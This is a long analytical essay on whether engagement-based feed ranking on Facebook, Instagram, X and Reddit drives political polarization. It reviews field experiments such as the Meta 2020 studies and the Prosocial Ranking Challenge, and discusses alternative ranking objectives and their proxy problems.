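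### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta and a large group of academics ran three experiments on consenting users from late September to late December 2020, a period that included the US presidential election. In one, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some of about 23,000 people on Facebook and for a separate sample on Instagram. One prediction, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, was that a chronological feed would reduce polarization over political issues.

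The chronological feed changed what people did and saw. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann 2023), Andy Guess of Princeton, a lead author of the study, said that people spent less time on the platforms and engaged less with posts. On Facebook, political content rose by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%, though such sources had made up less than 3% of the ranked feed. Uncivil content fell, and people saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, according to UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. In 2020, then, Facebook's ranking showed the average person less political content but more uncivil content than a chronological feed would have.

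People's attitudes did not detectably change. The estimated effect on affective polarization was smaller than 0.03 standard deviations, or at most about one degree on the 100-point scale.

The second experiment, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), reduced what people saw from "like-minded" sources, meaning friends, pages and groups whose predicted politics matched their own. These sources fell from 53.7% to 36.2% of what participants saw, and politically neutral sources filled more of the gap than opposing ones did. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% to 2.81% of views. Among 23,377 users, the experiment found no measurable effect on any of eight sets of attitudes. One of these was affective polarization, for which it could have detected a change as small as 0.019 standard deviations. Participants also engaged at a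 higher rate with the like-minded posts they still saw, so the ranking was not the only thing drawing them to such posts.

*Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) describes the third experiment, which removed all reshared posts from some Facebook feeds. People saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and they clicked and reacted less. Their opinions did not detectably change, but they knew less about recent events. Guess thinks they knew less because most political news on Facebook reaches people through reshares, and more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

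These results about attitudes don't contradict the evidence that ranking affects what people see. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles* makes this point, noting that Facebook's normal ranking showed people more uncivil language than the version with fewer like-minded sources.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

Bagchi and colleagues' criticism of the chronological-feed experiment concerns emergency changes that Meta made to Facebook's ranking. Meta introduced 63 of these "break glass" measures around the start of November 2020, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics now works. Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the new ranking cut views of misinformation by at least 24%. The ranking reverted in March 2021.

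If the chronological feed had 68.8% more untrustworthy content than the ranked feed, the ranked feed had about 41% less than the chronological one. Suppose the emergency measures cut such content by 24%, affected only the ranked feed, and covered the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days. By a rough calculation, the ranked feed would still have had about 32% less without them. The criticism therefore weakens the finding that ranking reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources, but the measures would need to have had a much larger effect to reverse it.

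The effect on the polarization results is harder to estimate. In the like-minded experiment, both attitude surveys took place after the election, while the emergency measures were in force. If Facebook's ranking showed people less inflammatory content than usual in those weeks, changing it would have made less difference than at other times.

The original paper on chronological feeds acknowledged that its results might have differed under another ranking system. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the project's researchers, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later responded to a broader charge. They strongly reject the claim that Meta was given control over how the project's variables were coded, but agree that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly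 mentioned the emergency measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings harder to replicate.

In the like-minded study, the academics had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But they relied on Facebook's internal classifiers to identify conservative users and political posts. Omitting the emergency measures also seems a real fault, since readers needed to know what "normal" ranking meant.

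### Turning X's ranking on and off

An experiment on X didn't need the company's permission because any user could switch between the ranked "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

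Before the experiment, 76% of participants used X's default ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore separately measure the effects of turning the ranking on and turning it off, whereas Meta's experiment had only turned it off.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
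| Policy priorities shared with Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative sentiment toward Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed on the chronological one. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning the ranking off did not reverse the shift. The estimated effect of turning it off was 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, precise enough to make a reversal of even a quarter of the original effect unlikely.

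Turning the ranking on or off did not significantly affect partisanship or affective polarization. On an index combining these two outcomes, the estimated effects were −0.004 standard deviations for turning it on and 0.002 for turning it off.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed introduced people to conservative political activists, and some people began to follow them. A chronological feed would have kept showing those activists' posts after the ranking was turned off. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who used the ranked feed during the experiment ended up with 60% more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who never switched.

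The table offers some further support. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, the new users' opinions were close to those of people who had been using it all along, as we would expect if the ranking changes people's opinions fairly quickly and then has little further effect. However, no group switched the ranking on and later off, so the experiment doesn't directly show that the shift lasts. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and more likely to have a college degree. The results held after the researchers reweighted the two groups to look alike, but the groups may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

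The new follows are some of the best field evidence for a preference shift, because they resulted from random assignment. But people may have discovered accounts that suited the views they already had. Opinions changed mainly among Republicans and independents and barely among Democrats, even though the ranking changed the political balance of Democrats' feeds more. Conservative posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% of the political posts that Democrats saw, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. Conservative messages probably persuaded people who were already open to them.

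The estimated effects of turning the ranking on come from only 1,206 people, and most of the individual results have only moderate statistical support. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects depend on the platform, the period and the owner's preferences. A ranking that favored content from both sides might push each side further in its own direction, or have no average effect.

### Why might polarization stay still?

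The missing effect on polarization is puzzling, since X's ranking amplifies hostile political posts. The experiments may have been too short. According to Boxell and colleagues (2022), affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020, or 0.026 a year. If engagement ranking caused an increase at that full rate, and turning it off stopped the increase without reversing it, the gap between people with and without it would be less than 0.007 standard deviations after three months. At that rate, the like-minded experiment, the more sensitive of the two, would have needed about nine months to detect an effect, and the chronological-feed experiment more than a year.

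So the Meta results are weak evidence about slow, cumulative effects. But the experiments' short duration can't fully explain their results, because feelings toward the other party can change in days. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how many posts expressing partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes 1,256 people saw on X, and moved their feelings toward the other party by about two degrees in ten days. In the six-month *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray and colleagues found that the gap between parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The longer experiment didn't have a larger effect, though the comparison is loose because the rankings differed.

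How much an experiment changes people's feeds may matter more than how long it lasts. In the like-minded experiment, participants saw 92 posts a day from like-minded sources instead of 143. If 7% of the missing posts were political, as in the median American user's feed, each person saw three or four fewer political posts a day. They also saw about 1.2 fewer uncivil posts a day, out of more than 250 posts in total. Such a small change would probably not make people like the other party noticeably more.

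X is a harder case, because about half the posts in both of its feeds were political. But turning on the ranking raised the political share only from 46.5% to 50.2%, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' experiment targeted the posts most likely to cause hostility. This suggests that switching from a ranked to a chronological feed is often too weak, or too poorly aimed, to affect polarization.

Changing the whole ranking can also have effects that cancel out, so a null result overall doesn't mean that each change had no effect. Facebook's chronological feed had less incivility and fewer like-minded posts, which might reduce polarization, but it also had more politics and more untrustworthy content, which might increase it. Guess told Grossmann that the net effect of so many simultaneous changes was hard to predict.

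Another explanation is that most Americans already had firm opinions about the two parties by the fall of 2020, and an election campaign is a difficult time to change them. The X results fit this, since opinions moved on fairly recent subjects, such as the war in Ukraine and the investigations into Trump, while party loyalties did not. If years of ranked feeds had already shaped these attitudes, though, one might expect newer or younger users to respond more. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that effects varied with age or with how long people had been on Facebook. Turning the ranking on for people who had been using a chronological feed didn't raise polarization either, but they had probably encountered ranked feeds before, on X or elsewhere, so this result doesn't show how someone would respond to a first exposure.

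People also get political information from television, podcasts and friends. Guess notes that Americans spend far more time watching television than using social media, and that television's measured political effects seem to be larger. If people look elsewhere for what a changed feed no longer shows them, the effect of changing the feed will be smaller still. Nyhan and colleagues found little evidence of this in their experiment, where participants' reported use of like-minded outlets outside Facebook changed by less than 0.07 standard deviations, if at all.

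Quitting Facebook is a stronger test than changing its ranking, because it removes the friends and posts as well. Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid people to stay off Facebook for about a month before the 2018 US midterm elections. An overall index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, but much of the drop came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Neither measure of affective polarization changed significantly. Quitting Facebook therefore didn't clearly have the effect that critics hoped to get from removing the ranking alone.

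None of these experiments changed the feeds of participants' friends or gave politicians and journalists a reason to write differently, so they miss any effect that comes from changes in what people post. They leave this explanation almost completely untested, unlike the others considered here. Facebook's 2018 ranking change applied to all users, so it could have had such an effect. Germano and colleagues linked it to a rise in affective polarization in Italy of about 0.12 standard deviations. That is four times as large as the effects the Meta experiments could have missed, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

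### The case that ranking is a minor cause

The experiments are compatible with both a large cumulative effect and none, so the history of polarization may be more informative. If polarization in the United States rose steadily, about 60% of the rise happened before Facebook was founded in 2004. Boxell and colleagues (2017) found that between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet and social media. They later compared a dozen countries and found no common trend in affective polarization, which fell in some of them, although people in all of them use many of the same platforms.

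The content of ordinary feeds supports the same conclusion. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median American saw on Facebook in 2020, and only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. The review *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* concludes that online echo chambers are smaller than offline ones and probably matter less than people have assumed. It also suggests that digital media may make people think their society is more polarized than it is.

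This evidence makes it unlikely that engagement ranking caused most of the long rise in American polarization. It is less informative about the past decade, because the comparison of groups with more and less internet use ends in 2012, four years before Twitter introduced its ranked feed. International differences don't rule out that ranking contributed either, since it might do more damage where two hostile parties already dominate politics. Cable news, talk radio and changes in the parties could explain most of the rise, and ranking could still have added to it.

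The average effect could also be near zero even if the effect on a small group was larger. A fifth of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States is more than 45 million people, and even a much smaller group could matter in a party primary, where few people vote. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and previous exposure to political or like-minded posts. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. This is evidence against a large effect on any of the groups they examined, but they tested showing people less like-minded content, and showing the same people more could have had a different effect.

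## Can a different objective reduce the harm without driving users away?

If the objective causes the harm, a platform should be able to serve people better by ranking for something else, even with the same data and equally accurate predictions. But a company will probably drop a new ranking that makes people leave. Researchers have tested several alternatives on live feeds. Platforms have tested many more, though most of what the public knows about those tests comes from leaks and from what employees have chosen to share.

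### Five rankings on three platforms

The longest independent test is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election. Stray and colleagues chose three rankings through a competition among researchers and picked two more themselves. Their browser extension applied one of the five to each participant's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, or left the feeds alone:

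- Uprank Bridging moved posts and comments up if they showed qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity or respect.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved items down for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and the like.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that contradict political stereotypes, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African Americans.
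- Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable.
- Add News inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to each person's usual topics, until they made up at most 15% of the feed.

Bridging usually means favoring content that people on opposing sides value, and only Diverse Approval does this directly. Its language model rated each post from 1 to 5 on behalf of each party, and the lower rating became the post's score. Suppose drivers would give the taunt about bus passengers a 5 and passengers would give it a 2, while both would give the explanation of the new routes a 3. The taunt has the higher average, 3.5 against 3, but the explanation ranks higher because its lower rating is 3 and the taunt's is 2.

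There is some evidence from a real platform that engagement from people with different politics can help identify better content. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, summarize a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. They cite a 2020 internal Facebook study that found comments were of much higher quality when the people engaging with them had diverse politics. X's Community Notes, which attaches readers' corrections to posts, also favors notes that people who usually disagree rate as helpful.

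### What changed and what didn't

The table shows the effect of each ranking compared with the platforms' defaults. The first two columns are in standard deviations, and the last three are in minutes per day. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
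| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Pooled, as reported | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | −0.20* | +0.32* |

Across all five rankings, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of 40. That would undo about two and a half years of growth, since the gap has widened by roughly 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. But the 1.5-degree change is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence is stronger for the full index, which also measures how comfortable people are having friends from each party.

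About half of the change seems to come from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement. Neither half is statistically significant by itself.

Stray and colleagues registered ten main outcomes in advance. With ten outcomes, one may look significant by luck, so a strict correction would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarization, with a p-value of about 0.02, would not meet that threshold, but the worsening of people's reported experiences would. All five estimates for polarization point the same way, which is somewhat reassuring.

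There was no detectable change in well-being, empathy across party lines, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other party's support for it. Knowledge of current events did not detectably change either, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

The measure of experience was based on whether people said they had recently learned something useful on each platform, made a meaningful connection, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Answers got worse mainly under Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Both added posts from sources people had not chosen to follow, and news can be depressing. Unfamiliar sources can't be the whole explanation, though, because Diverse Approval also added such posts and had almost no effect on these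 answers.

### Why did people spend more time on X?

The new rankings reportedly cut time spent on Facebook by about 7% and on Reddit by about 11%, but raised it on X by about 11%. The increase suggests that X's own ranking did not maximize time spent, because if it had, any change should have reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform doesn't always have to choose between its business and the public good.

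The pooled figures for time may not describe all five rankings, because they are almost identical to the figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings alone. A simple average of the five gives an increase on X of 0.13 minutes a day instead of 0.32. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to the usual meaning of bridging, cut time on X by about a sixth. The extension also changed all three sites at once, so some people may have moved to X because Facebook had become duller. If X alone adopted the ranking, people might not spend any more time there.

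Even so, the increase is plausible, because weights that bring X the most replies don't necessarily keep people reading longest.

### Who stayed, and how much of their feed changed

More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, but only 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed the first survey. These early departures shouldn't bias the comparison, because everyone saw their normal rankings for at least the first two weeks. Later losses are a bigger worry, since only 5,700 people answered the survey before the election and 3,739 answered the last one, in January. The share who answered a later survey was about the same in every group, which makes a serious bias less likely, but the results describe users who were unusually willing to stay in a long study.

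The extension also worked only on computers. Participants had to spend at least 30% of their social media time on a computer, and the extension recorded an average of less than nine minutes a day across the three sites. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media in total. The new rankings therefore reached only a small part of what many people saw. Changing the phone apps might well have a larger effect on both polarization and how much people use the platforms.

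### Moving only the hostile posts

A narrower change had a clearer effect. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. Flagged posts made up about 11% of what participants normally saw.

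For three days, everyone saw their usual feed. For the next seven, an extension moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added extra flagged posts for another. Each group had its own control group.

| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| People in the experiment, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, in degrees | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
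| Anger while reading, on a 100-point scale | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. The version published in *Science* in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Most participants didn't notice a change to their feed, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

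Adding a few hostile posts had about as much effect as removing nearly all of them. This could be chance, since the confidence intervals are wide. If it is real, a platform would have to remove most hostile posts to get a benefit as large as the harm from a modest increase.

The effect may also fade. In the final survey, a day after the experiment ended, the changes in anger and sadness were no longer significant. The two-degree figure measures only warmth toward the other party. In the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues, the comparable change was probably less than one degree, because part of the 1.5 degrees came from people's feelings about their own party. But that experiment changed less of what people saw, and most of its rankings did not target hostile posts.

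Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts. One reason may be that the flagged posts got no more engagement than milder political posts, so removing them reduced engagement little. However, The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, reports that people with cleaner feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the earlier figures, too, people liked a smaller share of posts with the cleaner feed (4.2%) than with the ordinary one (5.0%). The cleaner feed may therefore reduce engagement on X, though probably only slightly.

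### Won't companies fix the objective themselves?

A defender of the platforms could accept these results and still say that the problem will correct itself, because companies want people to come back next year. If engagement ranking fills feeds with junk, people will gradually lose interest, and companies will see this in their data and change the ranking weights.

A different objective has reduced the harm without driving users away at least three times, according to evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected. When YouTube switched from clicks to a mix of clicks and watch time in 2012, clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. Later, YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of a comparison group.

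In an experiment, Facebook removed several quality signals, including its penalties for clickbait and for pages stuffed with ads, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

In each case, a test of a few weeks would have favored the worse ranking. Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after one or two weeks, though they also compare the combined effect of many changes with a holdout group over six to twelve months. With a holdout, a company can detect that something has gone wrong, but it can't easily identify which of a hundred launches caused it. Automated search could make this harder, because a system like YouTube's, which writes and tests its own reward formulas, produces many more launches to check.

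In all three cases, the content also disappoints the person who clicks on it. Someone who opens a misleading headline soon finds that out, and may eventually stop opening the app. Hostile political posts are different if readers enjoy them, since much of the harm then falls on other people. A company that maximizes retention has little reason to prevent that harm. Readers who don't enjoy such posts may also stay, because in Kleinberg and his coauthors' model of moreish content, people leave only when a visit is no longer worth anything to them.

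Another reason to keep most of engagement ranking is that it helps retain users. Users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed for years saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users did.

### Asking users what was worth their time

Platforms can also give weight to predicted survey answers in the objective, and five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. Several said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of this.

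Such signals can improve a feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Another Facebook test used clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. That test cut inflammatory viral content by 8% to 10% and raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%.

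But survey answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and people's answers. In the bell-curve model used earlier, users would rate a post two standard deviations above average on such a prediction only 0.4 standard deviations above average. In that model's benign case, with a moderate prediction error, ranking by engagement selected posts 1.15 standard deviations above average. Careless answers probably explain part of the low correlation. Still, a survey model this weak is most useful as a correction to engagement, especially for kinds of posts where engagement is misleading.

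Companies can learn even less from broader surveys. When Facebook tested its 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. Germano and colleagues linked the same switch to more extreme political views. If they are right, Facebook's surveys did not detect this effect.

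### Facebook's "bad for the world" test

In 2020, Facebook also asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. An internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%, got more "bad" answers and fewer "good" ones than the average post.

Facebook then trained a model to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and demoted those posts. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that this made the posts less visible but also made people open Facebook less often. The company tried a weaker demotion, which left more of the posts in people's feeds but did not reduce visits, and approved it.

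This is the best-documented case of a company finding a ranking that users' own answers favored and then weakening it to protect usage. It doesn't show that the stronger version would have lost users for good, since visits might have recovered after a few months, as watch time did at YouTube. Concern about retention limited the correction, but the weaker version was still better than no change.

### When users can go elsewhere

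The defense of the platforms assumes that unhappy users can leave for something better. *How Does Competition Affect Exploration vs. Exploitation?* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) models how much this matters. It compares a myopic algorithm with a forward-looking one, which sometimes recommends something less promising to learn the user's tastes and make better recommendations later.

Suppose an experiment of this kind lowers a user's enjoyment by 1 point today and raises it by 1.5 points next year (the numbers are only illustrative). An impatient user who values next year's enjoyment half as much as today's gains the equivalent of 0.75 points for the 1 point lost, and is worse off. A company that values next year's gain at 90% of the same gain today counts it as 1.35 points, so it runs the experiment. If it has no competitor, it can keep doing so. Cao and colleagues find that a monopoly's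 forward-looking algorithm can hurt impatient users in this way, by showing them too much niche content.

When two companies compete, users can switch if one experiments too much. Each company then has to plan according to users' patience instead of its own, and a forward-looking algorithm always benefits users. But if users are impatient, a better algorithm is worth less to a company with a rival than to a monopoly. Both companies may still pay for one to avoid losing users to the other, and end up with lower combined profits than if neither had.

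So retention protects users better when they have another platform to switch to. The model leaves out the friends and groups that people lose when they leave Facebook. It also assumes that tastes are fixed and that recommendations matching them are good for users. Competition in the model therefore can't correct a feed that changes what people want, or one that satisfies its readers at other people's expense.

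### Ranking by declared values

A platform could let each person set their own objective instead of choosing a better one for everyone. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built such a system for X around Schwartz's 19 basic values, the same list that Epstein and colleagues used to study X's feed. A language model labels how strongly each post expresses each value. The system then combines these labels with the person's weights, much as X combines predicted actions with weights chosen by the company. For example, someone could give caring a high weight and dominance a negative one.

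In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants saw posts from their own X feeds in two orders, X's and one based on their values, and had to say which was which. The weight on each value came from a questionnaire in the first experiment and from controls that participants adjusted in the second. Participants could tell the two orders apart, but found it harder when the ranking used several values at once. On average, about 53% of pairs of posts kept the same order as in X's ranking, close to the 50% that a random shuffle would give.

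These experiments show that people can recognize a feed built on their values, but not that such a feed is better for them or that they would keep using it. Few people may even try one if they have to turn it on, since on most platforms only a few percent of users ever touch the ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

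What users say they want can also conflict with other goals. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what readers said they wanted, attacks on the other side remained about as common. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for dieting videos. In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse such a request if the videos are likely to do harm, but they don't answer the question.

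Another option is to penalize preference shifts, as Carroll and colleagues did in their simulation. The penalty reduced their long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, and a company would be unlikely to accept such a loss voluntarily.

### A better proxy is still a proxy

As Stray and colleagues also point out, a platform that stops optimizing for engagement has to optimize for some other number. Every objective described here replaces what people care about with something a computer can calculate.

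Before the Prosocial Ranking Challenge started, Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier that was supposed to detect nuance but mostly detected long comments. If a platform had used it, writers would have had a reason to pad their comments. The language model behind Diverse Approval was never systematically checked against real Republicans and Democrats. Even a perfect measure of approval from both parties could reward bland posts, or posts attacking a group that both parties dislike.

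Survey questions have similar weaknesses. Many people give nearly every post a 4 or a 5 out of 5, and the answers change with the wording. Former Facebook employees say the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the question partly measured what Facebook already wanted to demote. A penalty on preference shifts depends on an estimate of what people would otherwise have wanted. Carroll and colleagues trained a model for this, but it overrated the most manipulative recommender. A search for high scores would tend to find mistakes of this kind.

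The experiments so far have barely tested these weaknesses. The extension in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge usually reordered about 50 posts at a time, and the people who wrote those posts did not know about it. A platform would choose from thousands of posts, and authors would soon learn what the new ranking rewards. This stronger selection could eventually hurt users, as with engagement, if the new measure overrates the worst posts most.

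Some objectives are still better than others. A measure that correlates more closely with what people value does more good before optimizing it stops helping them, and a platform can check for when that happens. It could rank partly by predicted answers to one survey question and regularly ask a random sample of users different questions, keeping those answers out of the training data. If scores on the first question kept rising while the other answers stayed flat or got worse, the ranking would have started to raise scores without serving users better, and the platform would need to change the objective again.
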